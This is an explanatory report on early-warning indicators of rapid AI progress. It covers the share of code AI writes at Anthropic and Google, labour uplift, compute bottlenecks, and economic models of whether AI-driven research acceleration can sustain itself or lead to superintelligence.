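# Early-warning indicators of rapid AI progress: how to measure AI's contribution to AI research

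## What a rapid capability gain is, and what can be measured

AI research and development (R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and carry out a growing share of the experiments. A rapid capability gain is a period in which AI systems improve much faster than in the preceding years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the fast but largely steady progress of recent years with the extreme case, in which several years of advances happen within months.

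Nobody can directly observe AI's effect on the speed of progress, because that would require rerunning the same year at the same company without AI. Assessors instead rely on indicators, or proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for that effect.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI R&D, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work, while the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves it for full automation. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*,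 the blogger Linch (2026) places the field in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement, which makes sense only under a broad definition like Ord's.

### How AI research works today

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the research process into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a change to the training data or the learning algorithm, and decide which are most worth testing. Second, they design the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting datasets together. Third, they run it. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large experiment must be spread efficiently over many machines and monitored for signs of failure. Fourth, they analyze the results, which suggest the next ideas.

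AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own, do the most in the two middle stages. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. According to the essay, Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this order, as they thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

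The gap in judgement may be closing. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the rise from one model to the next is more informative than the 64%.

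### Why the loop might speed up, and why it might not

In the feedback loop, more capable AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Software improvements also feed back into research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

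Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one round of research doubles the effective workforce. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time, and the round after that is faster still. If it takes twice the work, the pace stays the same. If it takes three times the work, the round lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the loop fades. Chan, Winter and colleagues report estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data, that each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last in three subfields of AI research. If that held after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are demanding, and Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the data as limited and the modelling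 assumptions as stylized.

Compute, the supply of computing power, is probably the most important of the other bottlenecks. Researchers need it to test ideas, and a larger AI workforce does not by itself bring more chips. How much compute limits progress depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict large-scale results, which the evidence does not yet settle. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. If small experiments are informative enough, compute limits progress less, and more research might improve their predictions.

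Training data could also run short. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although models now learn coding and mathematics partly from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Some tasks may also be hard to automate and hold back everything that depends on them, but there is little direct evidence on which tasks these would be.

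Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Training runs can last three months or more. Ord shows that if the generation time is fixed, progress cannot grow to infinity by a finite date, as it does in some economic models, no matter how large each improvement is. That would require the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. This result is less reassuring than it may seem, because growth could still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

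Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But it concedes that the trend could flatten, for instance if chips or electricity run short. Experts at a 2025 workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or plateau. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) warns that people on each side can use their assumptions to explain away contrary evidence.

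### From research labour to capability

A simple chain connects the work that AI does with the capability of the models that result.

Research labour and experiment compute together produce better methods. Research labour is the work of people and AI agents, and experiment compute is the computing power they use to test ideas. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If reaching a fixed benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last year, the multiplier is 2. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers accumulated since a chosen base year.

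More effective compute makes models more capable, and assessors measure capability in two main ways. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, which puts models from different years on a common scale. A time horizon is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year and another with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later. In between, its researchers find two methods with multipliers of 1.5 and 2, which together triple effective compute. The second model's effective compute is therefore 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each tripling of effective compute adds ten points to a capability index, the index rises by 20 points over the year, ten from hardware and ten from methods.

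Now AI agents let the researchers work four times as fast. Experiment compute has not kept up, so methods improve only twice as fast, which multiplies effective compute by 9 over a year instead of 3. Training compute still triples, so effective compute grows 27-fold in total, which is three triplings, or 30 points. Capabilities therefore improve only 1.5 times as fast, even though the researchers work four times as fast. The new model then adds to the research workforce, which is the start of the chain.

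### Which indicators move first

In this report, a leading indicator is one that moves before capability starts to rise faster, and a lagging indicator is one that moves only afterward.

| What assessors measure | Place on the chain | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' results on research tasks | Ability available for research labour | Leads, since ability comes before use |
| Share of code and experiments that AI completes | Research labour | Leads, but follows ability |
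| Researchers' speed with AI | Research labour | Leads |
| Spending, compute use and staff time | Research labour and experiment compute | Mixed; hiring may react late |
| Compute multipliers and effective compute | Between research and capability | Slightly ahead of finished models |
| Speed of gains on an index or time horizon | Capability | Lags |
| Part of an acceleration that AI caused | The whole chain | Lags most |

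Whether an indicator is early or trailing depends on what an assessor wants to anticipate. Toner and colleagues class companies' internal use of AI as a trailing sign of automation, because companies adopt a capability only once it exists. The same measure can still give early warning of faster progress, since the extra research takes time to reach a trained model. Measuring the capabilities of trained models gives a later signal, because an assessor needs results from several models to tell a steeper trend from ordinary scatter. Early signals have a different weakness, because bottlenecks later in the process can prevent faster progress. For example, AI might do far more of the research while a shortage of compute for experiments leaves the pace of progress almost unchanged.

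### Three questions that people confuse

Measuring AI's contribution to AI research involves three separate questions: how much of the work AI does, how much faster researchers become, and how much faster capabilities improve. Public discussion often treats an answer to one as an answer to all three, but figures from Anthropic in 2026 show that the answers can differ widely.

The share of work that AI does depends on what counts as work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May. By another of Anthropic's measures, which Chan, Winter and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

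The second question is about labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work on every task, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The share of code that AI writes does not determine this. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll also asked about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which is close to labour uplift but not the same.

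Acceleration of progress, the subject of the third question, is the current rate of capability gains divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and put the figure at about 2. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also need to know the earlier period to interpret the figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the present with "a year ago", whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025.

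Linch points out that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of research work, because AI assistance does not directly add chips or data. For example, the invented developer above gains two triplings a year, one of them from training compute. To gain four while compute still supplies only one, its methods would have to improve three times as fast. Its researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because their experiment compute stays the same.

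### What makes an indicator credible

Some indicators have a threshold, a value at which a developer or government has said it will act. A bad indicator then leads to a bad decision or no decision. Five tests help separate better indicators from worse ones.

An indicator must measure what people claim it measures. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The count mainly measures the volume of code and is weak evidence of how much faster research goes.

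An indicator should also be hard to game. Benchmark questions leak into training data, sometimes by accident, and companies can publish strong results while leaving out weak ones. They have more reason to do this when crossing a threshold has consequences. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics partly because no single metric is reliable and one can offset the weaknesses of another.

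Assessors must be able to repeat the measurement over the years and get comparable readings. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum within two years, after which the test could no longer measure further progress. Studies that compare AI with people are hard to compare over time because the next group of participants will have different skills.

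The indicator has to change early enough for someone to act on it. How early depends on the response. A company can hold back a model within days, while legal safeguards can take years to establish. Staff numbers may change too late, because AI could take over researchers' work well before hiring changes.

Finally, outsiders should be able to check an indicator. Much of the most useful evidence exists only inside the companies, and giving an independent assessor access solves only part of the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, but other outsiders have to rely on their interpretation of it.

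## From faster researchers to faster progress

Assessors usually have a figure for one quantity and want to know another. For example, a company might report that AI does 80% of some kind of work, or that its researchers work four times as fast, but readers want to know how much faster AI will improve. People who accept the same measurements often disagree about what they imply for the pace of AI progress.

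### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work instant, and people must still do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take one day now takes 1 − f days, so speed rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). If AI takes over 80% of the work, the limit is 5. It rises steeply near full automation, to 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. An assessor who puts the share at 95% when it is 90% doubles the estimated limit.

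Real gains usually fall short of the limit because the automated part still takes some time. If AI does the 80% ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast, and time spent checking the AI's work lowers that further. The share f also has to describe how researchers spent their time before they had AI, so someone who now spends most of the day reviewing AI-written code cannot calculate it from their current schedule.

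Researchers can sometimes exceed the limit by changing how they work, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit, 1/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ)), in which σ describes how easily one research task can replace another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − f). With σ at 0.5, the limit for 80% automation (f = 0.8) rises from 5 to 25.

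Code merged per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold. Suppose coding took half of an engineer's time and every line of code required a fixed amount of other work. Then even if coding took no time, engineers could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise means engineers have substituted code for other work, or much of the extra code is worth little. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes*, a series of unpolished research updates, that under standard economic assumptions the rise implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. One reader objected that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

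### What labour uplift means

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt precisely defines labour uplift, which he calls "serial labor acceleration". His definition uses a hypothetical trade in which a company gives up all AI assistance and, in return, every employee does everything X times as fast, including thinking, coding and sitting in meetings. The labour uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade, considering only productivity. The company's computing power stays the same, so faster employees still have to wait for experiments to run.

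Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. This would speed up research more than hiring ten times as many people, because a larger staff has to divide the work and keep everyone informed, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

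Another common measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can greatly exceed labour uplift. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to make twenty charts that would have taken a week by hand. Without AI, the researcher would have made only the two charts that mattered. AI made the chart work perhaps forty times as fast but hardly sped up the research.

These differences matter when interpreting the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey in the spring. Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that the labour uplift at the time was only about 1.55x, and complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey's questions.

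### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, after METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, Cotra worked out how much labour uplift this would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates methods from hardware. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the speed of progress is the growth rate of compute multipliers plus that of training compute, both measured in logarithms. With training compute growing as before, doubling the total requires multipliers to grow faster by a factor of

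2 + (growth of training compute / growth of multipliers),

where both growth rates are those from before the acceleration. If training compute used to grow half as fast as multipliers, the factor is 2.5. If the two grew equally fast, it is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step goes from methods to labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which

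research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a).

Doubling both labour and compute doubles research output, but doubling only one raises it by less. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so the exponent a is 0.5 and, with compute fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. To find better methods two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.

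The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more researchers and buying more compute. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required uplift is about 10-fold, close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

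The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on *a*. Redwood Research prefers 0.55 and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, doubling progress takes an uplift of 4 to 5 if *a* is 0.7, and 21 to 39 if it is 0.3. Staff reports of an uplift of 5 or 30 could therefore also have matched some version of the calculation.

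The same sensitivity may explain a dispute from earlier in 2026. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which implies an uplift of about 40. Redwood Research replied that about 5 would be enough, and that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about 8. Setting a to 0.3 and letting training compute grow as fast as multipliers gives 39, so Anthropic's figure would fit a view in which compute matters much more than labour. Anthropic did not publish the model behind its figure.

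The result also changes if AI caused only part of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Using 1.7 instead of 2 in Cotra's first two steps lowers the required uplift from 6–9 to 4–6.

### Can labour replace compute?

Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra labour always helps, however little compute there is. Economists describe this property with the elasticity of substitution, again written σ but now applied to labour and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which companies increase the compute they use per worker. In Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output.

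Researchers can replace some experiments by choosing ideas more carefully, but how far this goes depends on how well small experiments predict large-scale results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they examined how far the companies shifted towards compute. Their first model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second model counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically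 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed much, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

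Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws on the events of 2026 to argue that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, the strongest bottleneck views must be wrong. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double research output, and overall progress less than doubles because training compute supplies part of it.

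However, Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and this would be hard to see in current data. With σ at 0.8, an uplift of 4 multiplies research output by 1.9, close to the 2 that Cobb-Douglas gives. An uplift of 100 multiplies output by 5.3 with σ at 0.8 and by 10 under Cobb-Douglas. With σ at 0.8, no uplift can raise output above 16 times its original level. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

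The table applies different assumptions to the same two uplifts and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. "Methods' share" is the part of progress that came from better methods before the acceleration; the rest came from training compute.

| Role of labour in research | Methods' share | Speed of progress at uplift 4 | Speed of progress at uplift 10 | Uplift needed to double progress |
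|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters (a = 1) | 2/3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.7 | 2/3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 2/3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5 (Cotra, upper end) | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 9 |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.3 | 2/3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |
| Complements, σ = 0.5, equal weights | 2/3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No uplift is enough |

An uplift of 4 could thus mean that progress is 30% faster or three times as fast. Better surveys of researchers would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the role of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,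 with twice the compute, and with both.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A doubling of progress does not show that the feedback loop can keep going unaided. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

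- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability grows when algorithmic efficiency grows.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first, the effect of research effort on efficiency, at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore required about twice the effort, which is how the condition accounts for diminishing returns. For the third, the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

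They estimate that each point of capability actually raises labour uplift by about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If labour uplift rose from 1 (no uplift) to 4 over the same period, each point multiplied it by about 1.09. On these numbers, one extra point of capability eventually produces only about 0.6 of another point, so the feedback loop fades.

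Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls from 15% to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if labour makes up only half of research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, a fourfold uplift doubles effort, and the estimate falls from 9% to about 4%.

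The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each recent ECI point must have added more uplift than the one before. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

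Even a loop that passes the test may produce only a spurt. Suppose training involves two equally expensive computations and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would only halve, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI progress might accelerate mainly on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing code, while broader abilities improve more slowly.

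Revenue can strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on compute and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* shows that this economic feedback, together with research advances in one sector that help others, can offset diminishing returns. The economic feedback probably works more slowly than software improvements.

### The extrapolation to superintelligence

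Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. For illustration, suppose progress now runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles each time AI advances by what used to be a year's worth. The next such advance takes six months, the one after it three months, then six weeks, and even infinitely many advances would take only one year in total. If each advance multiplies the speed by 1.4 instead of 2, the total is 21 months. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

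The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether the speed keeps rising than on the doubling that METR measured. Under Cotra's assumptions, going from twice the old speed to four times requires about five times as much labour uplift, even before ideas get harder to find. AI would have to supply that increase within months, and experiment compute could not become a tighter limit. The later steps in the series are also shorter than the three months or more that a large training run can take, so companies would need to improve models without waiting for such runs. The conclusion also requires that no company or government deliberately slows the work.

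Other forecasts from the same evidence are somewhat slower. Lifland and colleagues estimate when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress gives a date in the second half of 2027, even if automation causes no further acceleration. Extrapolating staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. That surprise is a reason to take the acceleration seriously but to doubt the model's precise dates.

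Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, mainly because compute could still become a bottleneck. Davidson also sees the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, as a sign that the feedback loop is somewhat stronger, since the same research effort produced more progress than expected.

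## Counting the share of code and experiments that AI completes

The calculations above start from labour uplift, which is hard to measure. The share of code that AI writes is much easier to count because software companies already record every change to their code, so it has become one of the most quoted signs of AI research automation. It is also easy to misread, because companies count different things and code is only an intermediate product of research.

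### How the count works

Engineers save their edits in bundles called commits. When their work is ready, they submit a merge request (also called a pull request), a proposal to add it to the team's shared code. A colleague or an automated checker reviews the change before anyone merges it. To calculate AI's share, an assessor has to choose a unit to count, a rule for deciding authorship, and a set of repositories, where companies store their code.

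AI's measured share of code can change greatly depending on whether you count lines or merge requests. Suppose a team merges ten requests. AI agents write four of them, at 500 lines each, and people write six, at 50 lines each. AI's share is 87% of the lines but only 40% of the merge requests. Counting lines gives more weight to long-winded code, while counting merge requests gives a one-line fix the same weight as a large new tool.

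Authorship is harder to determine when people and agents edit the same file. The simplest rule credits a whole commit to the agent if the agent labelled it. A finer method logs the text the agent produces and looks for the same lines in the merged code. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, an engineer rewrites 30 of them, and the agent then reformats the whole file. A rule that credits the last editor gives AI all 100 lines, while one that credits whoever wrote the content gives it 70. Both rules can miss code that an engineer copies from a chatbot into an editor. Anthropic says its staff worked this way before coding agents arrived, so its early figures for AI's share may be somewhat too low.

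The measured share depends heavily on which repositories are counted. METR (2026) noted in February that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share at 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week. That implies about 58 million public commits a week, out of 275 million on GitHub as a whole. If the figures cover the same period, roughly four fifths of commits are in private repositories and aren't counted. The 4.5% figure also excludes code written with other companies' tools.

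Experiments are also hard to attribute and count. A computing cluster logs each job and the account that launched it, but an agent often uses a researcher's account. An assessor also has to decide whether a test of 100 settings is one experiment or 100, and whether to weight experiments by their size. For example, if agents launch 950 runs of one chip-hour each and people launch 50 runs of 1,000 chip-hours each, AI launched 95% of the experiments but used about 2% of the compute.

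### What the companies report

Anthropic attributes over 80% of the lines merged into production code in May 2026 to Claude. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative, because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

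The eightfold rise in code per engineer supports that view. If Claude writes 80% of that larger total, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to have increased their own output by 60%. So much of the remainder is probably automatic code or unattributed work by Claude, and the share people write by hand is well below 20%.

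Accounts of the eightfold rise in code per engineer disagree about the starting point. The Next Web gives 2024, and The Decoder gives the period before coding agents. Anthropic's essay compares the present with 2021–2025 in its introduction and with 2024 in its main text. The difference is small because code per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024, so any of those years gives the same multiple. If the eightfold figure is measured against a baseline that includes 2025, when output had started to climb, the rise since 2024 would be slightly more than eightfold.

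The essay attributes the rise to the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is a mean, so a few people running many agents could account for much of it. The calculation divides total output by the number of active contributors, defined as everyone who wrote code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start writing small programs, they count as contributors and may lower the average.

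Google's share has risen quickly too. According to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. For OpenAI, the available evidence is what individual engineers say about their own work. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported such statements in January from engineers at both companies. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said he had written no code by hand for more than two months. These accounts show what is possible for enthusiastic users, who are not a random sample of either company.

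Surveys of the wider industry use a looser definition. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers how much of their code AI had "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025. The average answer was 42%, according to EconoTimes. Since this includes code that people wrote with AI's help, the figure would probably be lower under Anthropic's definition.

### The "90% of code" prediction

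In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He did not say whose code, or how to count it. That autumn, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then narrowed the claim to "many teams".

That October, Ryan Greenblatt disputed the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, he estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. Counting all useful code, even scripts that someone ran once, would bring the share closer to 90%. But even if AI wrote all of those scripts, they would need four times as many lines as the merged code to raise its share from 50% to 90%.

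The prediction looked worse for the software industry as a whole. The Information asked Claude to grade it after six months, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but it shows how much the share depends on whose code is counted.

Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. Anthropic's count of over 80% came after 14 months. Amodei was therefore months too early, but people who dismissed his prediction as absurd were further off.

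The more important disagreement is about how much more productive engineers would be if AI wrote 90% of the code. Greenblatt guessed that they would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that good teams still hold merged code to their usual standard, and said a gain below fourfold would be surprising. Neither had measured the value of the extra code.

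### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

How to interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output depends on the same question. If coding took half of an engineer's time and each line still needed as much other work as before, output could at most double. At eight times the output, each line would get at most a quarter of the other work it used to.

Much of the new code may need little thought because it adds little, or AI may have sped up the other work. At Anthropic, Claude automatically reviews every proposed change before it can merge, but human review has become a bottleneck.

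Kwa argued in July 2026 that the rise nevertheless implies that researchers have more than doubled their output. The simplest version of the argument uses the Cobb-Douglas formula from the previous section, this time for code and other work instead of labour and compute. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen M-fold while other work has not sped up, labour uplift is

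M^β.

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises to 3.2.

Kwa shows that the result barely depends on the degree of substitution that Cobb-Douglas assumes between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity σ of 0.5), researchers spend 17% of their time coding, so AI must make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to explain the eightfold rise. The time saved goes into other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 3), researchers spend 95% of their time coding, so a 4.2-fold gain per hour explains the rise, and the uplift is 3.1.

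This stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly vanishes when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, and Anthropic's figure is close to that. If code output rises 20-fold, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.4 when σ is 0.5 and 6.0 when σ is 2. Kwa's method is therefore unlikely to stay this robust as code output grows.

The result also depends on the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets this share, β, at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. If the share was a third, an eightfold rise implies an uplift of 2, and a smaller share implies a smaller uplift.

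The most doubtful assumption is that an average line of code is worth as much as before. AI might write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, while calling it "sketchy". Dividing by it reduces the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold. Longer code is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters, but AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier.

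Researchers might also write code that hardly matters. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page for viewing the connections between a project's tasks and code that redid all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. People may even spend too much time on such code because building it with AI is fun. To account for the possibility that AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, Kwa lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 and settles on about 2.5.

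Nate Rush of METR objects that a single metric cannot support such a large conclusion. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The table applies the simple formula to each of these discounts.

| Rise in useful code per person | Uplift if coding took 1/3 of the time | If it took 1/2 | If it took 2/3 |
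|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (no discount) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4-fold (Kwa's discount for length) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
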